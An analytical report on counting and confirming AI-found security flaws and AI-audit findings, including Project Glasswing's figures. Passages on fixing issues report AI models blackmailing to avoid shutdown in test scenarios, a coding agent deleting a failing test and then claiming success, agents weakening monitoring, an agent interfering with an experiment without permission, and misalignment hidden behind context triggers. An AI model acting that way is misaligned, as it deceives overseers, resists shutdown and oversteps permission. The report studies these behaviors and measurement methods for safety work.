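The sifting saved maintainers a lot of work. An ImageMagick maintainer said that it used to take 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report. At half an hour each, 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 hours to read, while 99 reports take about 50. Microsoft's researchers spent some of the time this saved on checking the findings themselves, at two days for each of six projects. That is 12 working days if one person checked each project, or 84 if all seven did, so each report took between one and seven hours of their time.

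The drop from thousands of findings to 99 reflects the removal of both duplicates and mistakes, so it can't be read as a confirmation rate. If 2,800 of 3,000 raw findings were duplicates, for example, the 99 would be about half of the 200 distinct findings. Reports of such figures should give the count after every stage.

It's also debatable whether all 99 are confirmed issues, since Microsoft's own staff checked what its model found. The 55 repairs are firmer evidence, because volunteers with no stake in the model's reputation thought those problems worth fixing. The other 44 may be just as real but not fixed yet.

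### Estimating a confirmation rate from a sample

A program with more findings than it can check can estimate how many are real by checking some of them and calculating the share confirmed. As of October 2026, Anthropic had checked by hand about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate software flaws, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Calculating the share requires both the number checked and the number confirmed. Microsoft announced that its MDASH scanner had led to the discovery of 16 catalogued Windows flaws, but it gave neither the number of candidates nor a false positive rate, as iTnews noted in *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*.

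Suppose that a program has 1,000 distinct findings. It draws 60 at random, puts them all through the full procedure, and confirms 45. The estimated confirmation rate is 45 ÷ 60 = 75%. A different 60 would have given a somewhat different answer, and the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, expresses that uncertainty:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the rate in the sample (0.75), n is the sample size (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 63% to 84%, so the full set probably contains between 630 and 840 real problems. Checking four times as many findings would roughly halve the interval's width. If 180 out of 240 were real, it would be 69% to 80%.

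The interval is valid only if the sample is random and the findings are independent. Reviewers who choose which findings to check tend to start with the clearest reports, which raises the rate. If 20 of the 60 findings come from one faulty component, they will probably all be confirmed or all be rejected, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests. It is often worth sampling each severity level separately, because the overall rate can be high even when the rate for the most severe findings is low.

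Findings that reviewers could not settle should stay in the denominator of the confirmation rate. Dropping six unsettled findings from the sample of 60 would raise the rate from 75% to 83% without anyone confirming another issue.

### AI auditors on BixBench Verified-50

An audit's result can depend more on how strictly reviewers match findings to real problems than on the choice of auditor. Tu and colleagues showed this in April 2026 with BixBench, a benchmark of bioinformatics tasks for AI agents. They used a subset of 50 tasks that independent experts had reviewed again, the source of the 17 revised tasks and 24 issues mentioned earlier. Five AI models audited all 50 tasks for mismatches between the instructions, reference solution, grading script and computing environment.

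Another language model then compared the findings with the experts' issues under two standards. In an exact match, the finding identifies the same root cause as the expert's issue, so one repair would resolve both. In a partial match, the finding points to the right area but doesn't identify the exact problem.

| Auditor | Findings, all 50 tasks | Known errors matched exactly (of 24) | Matched at least partly (of 24) | Findings on revised tasks that matched exactly |
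|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 11 | 23 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 12 | 21 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 13 | 19 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 8 | 14 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 9 | 14 | 47% |

Under the exact standard, single models caught between a third and just over half of the known errors, and 23% to 47% of their findings on the revised tasks matched a known error. Under the looser standard, they caught 58% to 96% of the errors, and 56% to 83% of their findings matched. The judge's instructions were also generous, because it had to choose "partial" when unsure whether a finding was a partial match or no match. Newer models may well do better, but readers would still need to know which standard was used to score them.

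The number of findings a model produced did not reliably predict how many errors it pinpointed. Claude Opus 4.6 pinpointed the most errors with 66 findings, while Gemini 3.0 Flash pinpointed two fewer with 114. Under the looser standard, however, models with more findings caught more errors, probably because a model that raises many concerns about a task is more likely to land near the real error. A program that accepts vague matches will therefore reward models for producing more findings.

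Tu and colleagues call the last column "finding alignment" and warn that it isn't a true confirmation rate. It can be too low because the experts missed some problems. In one task, the reference solution dropped two samples and the agent wasn't told. All five models reported this but the experts had not, so five apparently good findings counted as misses. The figure can also overstate what a user would get, because it excludes findings on the 33 tasks that the experts didn't revise. Across all 50 tasks, the paper's figures imply that 51 of 383 findings, or 13%, exactly matched a known error.

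The percentages are also based on few findings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47% is 8 out of 17 findings, with a Wilson interval of 26% to 69%. GPT-5.4's 23% is 10 out of 43, with an interval of 13% to 38%. The intervals overlap, so this isn't strong evidence that one model is more accurate than the other.

Combining the five models helped with detection. Together they pinpointed 20 of the 24 errors for less than $15, but they produced 383 findings to sort. Keeping only errors that at least three models had pinpointed would have cut the 20 to 11. Agreement between models is a good reason to check a finding first, but the other findings are still worth checking.

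Someone also went through all 272 findings that matched nothing, which took under an hour, or about 13 seconds each. Most were easy to dismiss. They included general complaints about grading and requests for information the agent already had. This check was much lighter than the one curl's maintainers do, which takes hours or days per report.

### Comparing AI judges with people

In audits of AI behavior, deciding whether a finding is real often starts with an AI judge that reads transcripts, as in Petri. A program should check the judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with those of people who haven't seen them.

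Raw agreement is the simplest comparison, but it misleads when the behavior is rare. If 2% of transcripts contain the behavior, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human rater 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the judge that never flags anything gets 0.

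Tu and colleagues tested how much their matching results depended on the judge by giving the same 247 pairs of findings and known issues to three different models. With three possible verdicts, the judges agreed on 79% to 88% of pairs, and kappa ranged from 0.67 to 0.81. That's fairly good agreement, but the headline result still varied with the judge. Of the 24 errors, the five auditors together had pinpointed 20, 19 or 17, depending on the judge. The counts varied less on the looser standard, at 23, 24 and 23.

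These figures show agreement between models, which may share mistakes that a person would not make. The researchers also checked by hand every exact match behind the main result and found none wrong. This is good evidence that the judge didn't invent matches, but it doesn't show whether the judge rejected real ones. Petri's practice of having people read the worst transcripts has the same gap, because nobody reads the ones that the judge scored as harmless. Human raters need a random sample of both the items the judge flagged and the ones it didn't.

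A detector can also have high accuracy but a low confirmation rate. Wei and colleagues report 47 validated vulnerabilities in an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, and a detection accuracy of 89%. If a detector were right 89% of the time on both safe and unsafe answers, and 50 of 1,000 answers were unsafe, it would correctly flag about 45 and wrongly flag about 105, so only 30% of its flags would be real. Anyone who reports a judge's accuracy on rare behavior should also report the confirmation rate for its flags.

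The same problem affects estimates of how often agents misbehave in real work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) describes how Transluce, a research organization, used AI judges to search 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that oversold their success or weakened the monitoring of their work. One agent deleted a test it couldn't get to work, then announced that it had converted the set of tests. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. The judge found severe weakening of monitoring in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public collection.

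The sampling interval around that figure is narrow, about 1.6% to 2.3%, but it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of clean sessions as severe, about half of the cases it marked severe would be false positives. Transluce refined its rubrics with a particular focus on avoiding false positives among severe cases.

### Handling disagreement between experts

Some findings remain disputed after careful checking. Transluce's rubrics have the judge mark a case as a "tough call" separately from its verdict, so readers can see how much of a total depends on close decisions. In the BixBench audit, 48 of the 272 unmatched findings were objections to scientific choices that the researchers considered defensible. The experts' revisions were also open to dispute. One added an instruction for agents to give an answer as a decimal, although the grader already accepted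 percentages.

A program can measure such disagreement by having two people review each finding separately. In the sample of 60, suppose both reviewers call 42 findings real and 12 not real, and they split on the other 6, with each calling 3 of those real. They agree on 90% of findings. Since each calls three quarters of the findings real, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, so kappa is about 0.73. If a third reviewer then accepts three of the disputed findings, the total is again 45. The program could report a confirmation rate of 75%, with a range from 70% if every disputed finding is rejected to 80% if every one is accepted.

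Expert reviewers who agree on what a model did may still disagree on whether it was wrong. In one Petri scenario, models tried to report a company for putting sugar in candy. Some reviewers would probably call that a serious failure of judgment, and others a harmless quirk of an artificial test. More reruns won't settle the disagreement. If many disputes are about the same point, the developer should write a rule for it and have the reviewers decide those cases again, rather than have a third reviewer settle them one at a time.

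## Checking that a confirmed issue has been fixed

The fix rate is the share of confirmed issues that a program's engineers have fixed. Two programs can calculate it differently from the same records. With AI models, it's also often unclear whether a fix removed the problem or only stopped it from appearing in the test that found it.

### Calculating the fix rate

*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) gives rules for counting both fixed issues (the numerator) and confirmed issues (the denominator). It covers companies deciding whether to release software with known flaws, but most of its rules also suit the oversight of AI systems.

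The fix rate is the number of issues fixed divided by the number confirmed, counting each issue once and only if it affects the version in question. Program B in the invented example fixed 60 of its 90 confirmed issues, or 67%. Dividing by its 150 candidate findings would give 40%, which is lower only because the candidates include false alarms and duplicates. A company running five overlapping scanners would then look worse than one running a single good scanner, even if both fixed the same flaws.

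The numerator of the fix rate includes only flaws that are gone from the product customers receive. A mitigation, such as a firewall rule that blocks a known attack, leaves the flaw in place, so the issue counts only in the denominator, and the program reports the mitigation on a separate line. If 15 of Program B's 60 fixes were mitigations, its fix rate would be 50%, with another 17% mitigated.

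A repair doesn't count as a fix until it has shipped. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, the fix rate by mid-November was 56% counting every repair, or 14% counting only those in an official release.

Sistany also wants companies to publish the scope and settings of the search next to the fix rate, because a company can raise that rate by searching less. He concedes that other counting rules would be defensible. But two programs' fix rates can be compared only if both programs declare their counting rules.

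A report should give the number of open issues alongside the fix rate, since a 90% rate leaves 10 issues open out of 100 but 1,000 out of 10,000. The list of open issues needs protection, because an attacker who obtained it would have flaws that somebody has already located, confirmed and rated.

### Which issues stay open

A program that fixes 60 of 100 issues has probably removed less than 60% of the risk because, according to Sistany, teams tend to do the easy repairs first. For example, updating an old component in code that nothing reaches is easy, but the flaw was useless to attackers. If the designers of two connected services put the trust boundary in the wrong place, the flaw is hard to repair and useful to attackers because so much depends on that boundary.

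His counterexample is a memory error in a parser, the code that interprets incoming files or messages. Such a flaw usually takes little work to fix, but attackers will pay a lot for it if they can send the parser any input they like. He therefore makes only the weaker claim that the issues left open skew toward deep design flaws.

This argument about how teams order their work is plausible, but it includes no data on which issues they leave unfixed. Something similar probably happens with AI models, since blocking one jailbreak takes less work than making a model more honest in general. Reporting the fix rate for each severity level would show whether a program is leaving its worst issues open.

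### Why time-to-fix figures mislead

Many organizations report how long they take to fix flaws. This figure can hold steady or even improve while a growing share of flaws goes unfixed. The best evidence is about operators applying software patches, usually written by someone else, so it doesn't cover AI models or how fixes are written.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalog of software flaws that attackers have exploited. The more than 13,000 organizations in Verizon's study of these flaws fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. Yet the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held at nine days, Abbasi (2026) reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. That median comes from Qualys, a security vendor that supplied data to Verizon and gives more detail in *The Broken Physics of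 Remediation*.

| Measure | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days from detection to closure | 9 | 9 | Qualys |
| Mean days from detection to closure | 32.0 | 23.6 | Qualys |
| Cases to deal with | 295.8 million | 527.3 million | Qualys |
| Cases closed | 96.4% | 91.1% | Qualys |
| Cases still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% | Qualys |
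| Flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% | Verizon |
| Median days to patch a flaw fully | 32 | 43 | Verizon |

The nine-day median covers only closed cases, so a case that stays open is left out however old it gets. Organizations closed far more cases than the year before, but the workload grew by 78% and they fell behind, even though the mean closing time improved by 26%.

An oversight program can avoid this problem by using survival analysis, which means following every confirmed issue from the start and reporting the share still open after 7 days, 28 days and so on.

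Qualys's figure of 91% of cases closed and Verizon's figure of 26% of flaws fully fixed presumably measure different things. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case, while Verizon presumably counts a flaw as fully fixed only when an organization has patched it everywhere. A company that patched 91 of 100 affected machines would then score 91% on Qualys's measure and zero on Verizon's. An AI developer with several model versions in service has a similar choice between counting fixes for each version and counting an issue as fixed only when every version is, because retraining the newest version doesn't help customers who still use an older one.

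Qualys also proposes multiplying the number of vulnerable machines by the days each stays exposed. A flaw on 400 machines produces 400 exposure-days if the operator patches them all in a day, and 40,000 if patching them all takes 100 days. For an AI model, a developer could count the conversations or agent runs that occurred while an issue was open. Qualys concludes that only automation can close the gap, but it sells tools for automated repair, so its conclusion deserves more skepticism than its counts.

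### What counts as a fix for an AI model

Suppose an oversight program confirms that a coding agent sometimes deletes tests it can't pass and then reports success. The developer could try to fix this in at least four ways.

| Repair | What could remain | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The same habit in another form, such as weakening a test instead of deleting it | Fixed, if it passes a retest |
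| Add a filter that blocks the deletion | The habit itself, and any deletion the filter doesn't recognize | Mitigated |
| Take away permission to delete files | The habit itself, and other ways to disable a test, such as emptying the file | Mitigated |
| Withdraw the feature | Older versions that customers still run | Fixed in this product, with the lost feature noted |

The last column applies Sistany's rule to a kind of system he didn't write it for. A permission that reliably prevents deletion may well protect users better than retraining that mostly works, and a release decision should give such controls full credit. They should still be counted separately, because the behavior could return if someone loosened the control or put the same model in another product.

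### Treating the symptom

Retraining is the hardest of these repairs to judge, because a model can learn to pass a test while otherwise changing little. Anthropic faced this problem after finding in 2025 that AI models, including its own, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempts to fix this behavior.

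Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved at an average rate of 22% on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaved well in very similar scenarios lowered that rate only to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts lowered it to about 1%.

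Training so close to the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, even though, by that number, the issue was nearly fixed. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is likely to "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem."

A different set of training data achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. In this data, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, whereas in the tests the model itself faced the dilemma.

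The researchers think the main cause was a gap in earlier safety training, which was almost all chat and rarely showed the model using tools. They still think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak. The developer therefore has to decide whether a confirmed issue is the whole problem or an example of a larger one.

A repaired model can also keep a bad behavior that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They then trained these models on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, as in the insecure-code training data, the rate of misaligned answers was about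 ten times higher, at 0.41%.

That is still a low rate, so the repair removed most of the problem. The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the insecure code with good examples from the start. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. Retesting with only the standard questions would have missed nearly all of these misaligned answers.

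A repair that works in chat can also fail when the model works as an agent, so a developer that repairs an agent needs to retest it as an agent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training models on documents meant to shape how aligned they were changed their behavior on tests close to the training data, but made no difference on tests where the models worked as agents. Anthropic did improve behavior on agent tests by training on documents about Claude's principles, so the result probably depends on the details of the training.

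### A retest in four parts

For the coding agent that deletes tests, a retest could go as follows:

1. Rerun the original case on the repaired system, with the same prompt, tools and settings.
2. Try fresh variants, such as other programming languages, tests that the agent could weaken instead of deleting, and prompts that resemble the data behind the original problem.
3. Test unrelated behavior, including whether the agent still deletes an outdated test when a user asks it to.
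4. Repeat all of this after the next model update.

The original case needs many reruns, as it did when someone first reproduced it. After n clean runs in a row, the failure rate p could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as roughly:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. Suppose the agent deleted tests in 3 of 100 runs before the repair. Its true rate might have been as low as 1%, and at that rate it would pass all 100 reruns 37% of the time even without a repair.

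Automated software repair has a similar weakness. Sistany notes that research systems produce "plausible" patches for more than 80% of flaws in some benchmarks. A patch typically counts as plausible if it stops the original attack and passes the existing tests, even if nobody has tried a new attack on it.

Someone outside the repair team should write the fresh variants, and the developer should keep them out of training. New scenarios can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a new scenario in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as a research agent on an experiment that raised concerns about AI welfare. The model had scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for blackmail and similar behavior, but in this scenario it interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, although it told the team each time.

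The researchers had refined that scenario partly against Opus 4.5, so 40% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in real use. It is also not evidence that the blackmail repair failed, since openly stopping an experiment is a different behavior. A reasonable rule is to reopen the issue when a close variant fails and record a new one when the failure would need a different repair.

Testing unrelated behavior matters because good training data can have bad side effects. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training four models on examples of good behavior in one area made them behave worse in a related area, for all three pairs of areas tested. Most of the harmful effects were within those pairs. But safety training also raised one small Llama model's rate of misaligned answers about privacy to 13%, which a retest limited to safety would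 not have detected.

Later updates can undo a repair or create a new problem. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), models became steadily less safe over repeated rounds of training in which each model served as its own teacher. Training on a fixed set of answers from the initial teacher did not have this effect. According to the paper, general capability tests may not reveal the change, so checks repeated after an update have to include the safety tests.

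There is also some evidence that repairs can last. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards. But this was a fairly easy test, because the tasks were meant to make the model more harmless. Training that rewards only success at coding could undo more of the improvement.

### The ARES retest

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest published before-and-after results. It describes a system that red-teams a model and then repairs it. An attacker model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a believable request, such as a forensics expert asking how to make a convincing deepfake for a courtroom demonstration. A judge model then scores the answer.

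ARES also attacks the reward model, which scores answers during training. A reward model that scores a harmful answer highly would train the main model to repeat it. ARES therefore retrains the reward model first, then uses it to retrain the main model, in this case Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

Red-teaming found failures in 63.5% of attempts before the repair and 4.3% in a second round afterwards. These are shares of attempts, not of distinct issues, so they don't show what fraction of issues were fixed.

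Liang and colleagues ran the second round themselves with their own tool, ARES. The results are good evidence that the repair worked against new attacks of the kind ARES generates, but weaker evidence about other attacks. ARES covers only single text requests, and the researchers did not design it to defend against some well-known techniques, such as adding a specially computed string of characters to a prompt. If the second round had 4,000 attempts, like the first, about 170 still succeeded. The researchers describe the remaining failures as more ambiguous.

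Results on two outside benchmarks, both public sets of harmful requests, make the improvement more convincing. The share of fully safe answers rose from 75% to 95% on HarmBench and from 79% to 97% on StrongReject. A judge model scored the answers. When three human reviewers checked 100 answers from the red-teaming, they agreed with all of the judge's "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones.

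The researchers also used a benchmark called XSTest to measure over-refusal, a model's tendency to reject harmless requests. The original model wrongly refused 11% of these requests. General training in helpfulness lowered that to 7%, and the safety repair then raised it to 10%, no worse than in the original model.

That result depended on training examples designed to prevent over-refusal. Without them, the repaired model scored even higher on StrongReject, at 99%, but wrongly refused 19% of harmless requests. That version would have scored better on a retest that measured only safety.

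## Project Glasswing: one program in several units

Project Glasswing searches software for security flaws and does not audit the behavior of AI models. Anthropic started it in April 2026, mainly using its Mythos Preview model, to find flaws in important programs before attackers had equally capable models. It is the best-documented public case of an AI-led search at this scale. The program appears to be over 90% accurate or under 1% complete, depending on which published counts one divides.

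The program has two parts. About 50 partner organizations searched their own software, and Anthropic reported in May that they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about a month. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the detailed public figures cover only those scans.

An open-source finding starts as a candidate from a Claude model. One of six outside security firms may then reproduce it, rate its severity and write a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates to maintainers without this check, for instance when a project asks for every candidate. The maintainers decide whether to fix the flaw.

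Anthropic (2026) posts running totals on a dashboard, along with a ledger of individual findings. Each ledger entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the company never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding.

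This is a strong safeguard against rewriting findings afterwards, but it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries, while the company counted 37,966 candidates, so outsiders have to take the larger number on trust.

### Counts from May to November

| | May 22 | August 26 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
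| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Marked withdrawn in the ledger | – | 245 | 419 |
| Marked duplicate in the ledger | – | 2 | 1,654 |

Anthropic (2026) posted most of the May and November figures as totals on its dashboard. The August review figures appear in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The other August figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). That article appeared in September, so later comparisons date its figures to September. The figure of "about 2,300" is the sum of the ledger entries marked as disclosed and those marked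 as fixed.

Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and is the program's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 1,654 duplicates in the text and 1,670 in a table. Only 1,654 makes the ledger's categories add up to 7,349.

Anthropic's headline figures in May covered a narrower group, the 6,202 candidates that Mythos rated high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. The 1,596 reports and 97 patches in the table cover all severities, so dividing them by figures for the narrower group would give a meaningless rate.

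### Success rates under different denominators

| Rate | May | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged real ÷ reviewed | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Judged real ÷ all candidates | 7.5% | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Patched ÷ reported to maintainers | 6% | 18% | 12% |
| Patched ÷ all candidates | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Marked fixed in the ledger ÷ all candidates | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

All of these rates are arithmetically correct. The top row is an estimate of how often the model is right when somebody checks. The bottom row is a poor measure of how well the program gets flaws repaired, because maintainers can't repair a flaw that nobody has told them about. The share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched is a better measure. It fell from 18% to 12% between August and November because Anthropic more than doubled the number of reports while the number of patches rose by half.

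The fix rate can't be calculated exactly because some of the 629 patches followed reports that no outside firm had reviewed, and the dashboard doesn't list those patches separately. The rate is at most 629 ÷ 6,009, or about 10%, which assumes that every patch was for a finding that a firm had confirmed.

### Whether the reviewed findings represent the rest

Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity findings, so the reviewed findings were not a random sample. This is sensible for protecting users but makes the results hard to generalize. In May, Mythos had rated 27% of all candidates critical or high-severity, but roughly 92% of the reviewed findings came from those two levels.

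Anthropic extrapolated only within the high and critical group. It multiplied the 6,202 candidates by 62.4% and concluded that Mythos was on track to have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This estimate is reasonable if the 1,752 assessed candidates resembled the 4,450 not yet assessed. It would be too high if reviewers tended to start with the clearest reports.

The evidence for extending the 90.6% to all 23,019 candidates is much weaker. The May totals imply that firms had reviewed about 148 lower-rated findings and judged 139 of them (94%) real. That rate is encouraging, but the sample covers less than 1% of the lower-rated candidates, and Anthropic didn't say how it was chosen.

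Without assumptions about the unreviewed candidates, the November figures show only that between 16% and 99% of all candidates are real. Reviewing a random sample of 400 would narrow that range to about five percentage points either way and take roughly 6% as much work as the reviewing the firms had already done. Anthropic could still review the most severe findings first and set aside a small part of its reviewing capacity for the sample.

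Selection also affects the figures on severity. In May, the firms agreed with Mythos's rating of high or critical for 69% of the findings they judged real, and in the dashboard's November comparison they agreed for 96%. The November comparison covers only findings in the ledger. Because Anthropic gives priority to reporting severe flaws, findings that the firms had downgraded were probably less likely to be included. Claude may also have improved at rating flaws.

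Maintainers were much less likely to agree with Claude's ratings. Among findings that both had rated by September, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says maintainers apply project-specific rules that the model doesn't have when it assigns a rating.

### Duplicates and withdrawals

VulnCheck doubts the stated rate of 94.2% because it had gone up even though Anthropic had marked far more findings as duplicate or withdrawn than as fixed. VulnCheck suspects that Anthropic never updates the rate with what it learns after review.

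VulnCheck is right that the rate doesn't subtract duplicates. Anthropic says so in its glossary, where it also counts "won't fix" findings as true positives. These are real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. The 94.2% is therefore the share of reviewed findings that describe a real bug, including bugs that are already known or unlikely to be fixed.

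Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports a smaller test in which professional testers checked 97 high and critical findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service. One was invalid, 11 were real but duplicates, and 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure. In this test, counting duplicates as correct raises the scanner's accuracy from 88% to 99%.

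VulnCheck's figure of 4.4% also understates how common duplicates are, because it divides them by all 37,966 candidates. Anthropic marks duplicates only in the ledger, where they make up 23% of the entries. If every duplicate and withdrawal had been among the findings that firms judged real, removing them would cut the 94% to 62%.

The true reduction is probably much smaller. After finding the duplicates, Anthropic lowered its count of reports sent directly to maintainers, but not its count of reports sent after outside review. This suggests many of the duplicates had never gone through review and so did not affect the 94.2%.

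In the ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding matched another of Anthropic's own. Flaws that were already known go under "withdrawn," together with retracted findings and entries that Anthropic replaced after editing the details. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. It has better evidence for this concern in its September analysis, where it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

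Between August and November, the published number of reviewed findings rose by 1,368, but the number judged real rose by 1,433. The number judged not real therefore fell from 432 to 367, a drop that neither side mentions. Anthropic or the firms must have changed some earlier verdicts or removed some findings from the count. There may be a good reason, such as a firm correcting its mistakes, but the share judged real can't have risen to 94.2% entirely because new findings were more accurate.

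### What curl's rejections show

VulnCheck also points to curl, whose maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner were not vulnerabilities. They had accepted six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine. The final acceptance rate was lower, at five out of 45.

This is weaker evidence against the 94.2% than it looks. OSS Scanner sends its reports without human review, and the rate covers only reviewed findings, so it doesn't include curl's 45. Anthropic had also rated 44 of them low severity, while the reviewed findings were mostly high or critical.

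The two sides also use different standards. The outside firms count a real bug as valid even if it falls outside the project's threat model, its statement of which attacks it tries to prevent. Many of the reports that curl classed as ordinary bugs might have passed by that standard, and the scanner's success rate could be as high as 91%, close to the rate in Anthropic's reviews.

Even so, the maintainers have good reason to complain. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that 80% of the scanner's supposed vulnerabilities were ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, and says curl may reconsider taking part.

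Giving the model a project's threat model before the search may prevent some of these disputes. The Apache Software Foundation, which took part in Glasswing, says in *Security scanning at Foundation scale* that it did this for each project it scanned. It reports few false positives, though it was judging its own scans.

### Why so few fixes appear

VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes is too low. *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by the German technology site KIberblick, explains that the count includes only findings marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. From August to November, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. VulnCheck itself found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public vulnerability catalogue, which also suggests an undercount.

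Deliberate delay may explain part of the gap. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes a policy of waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. Anthropic also updates the ledger in infrequent batches.

A larger omission from the ledger is the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and privately fix in their own software. There are signs that partners are fixing many of these. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that notable organizations disclosed in June, 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, though some of that increase may have come from other tools. Private fixes can raise the total for Glasswing as a whole, but they don't change the 12% for open-source reports.

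In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of open-source patches. Many reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some patches went unnoticed because projects didn't announce them, and maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The point about timing has weakened since then. By August 26, at least 90 days had passed since Anthropic sent the 1,596 reports it had counted in May, and it knew of 421 patches in total. Even if all of them were for those early reports, maintainers had patched only 26% of the group. Patches Anthropic didn't know about would raise that figure, but it is hard to believe that waiting was the main problem.

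Anthropic also said that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only the 75 that maintainers had patched, out of 530 serious bugs reported by May.

Part of the delay occurs before findings reach maintainers. By November, the outside firms had judged 6,009 findings real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after review. The gap of 4,147 had more than tripled since May. Some of those findings were duplicates or already known, so the queue is shorter than the gap, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is holding back many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them.

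VulnCheck adds that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it tracked, and asks whether such flaws are useful to attackers. But the low number could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time.

A slower and more selective program can achieve a much higher fix rate than Glasswing. KIberblick's publisher runs its own AI-assisted search, which checks every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, or roughly 96, compared with Glasswing's 629. KIberblick has an interest in promoting this approach, and its publisher's search covers 15 projects, which avoids most of the strain of working with Glasswing's 680.

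### Firefox, where one organization found and fixed the flaws

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. By late May, maintainers of the 281 open-source projects that received Anthropic's own reports had patched 97 vulnerabilities in total. Mozilla's engineers know Firefox well and can fix what they find without waiting for a volunteer in another organization to read a report.

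Anthropic gives the same explanation for how quickly its corporate customers patched vulnerabilities. In three weeks, they used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100, mostly in their own code.

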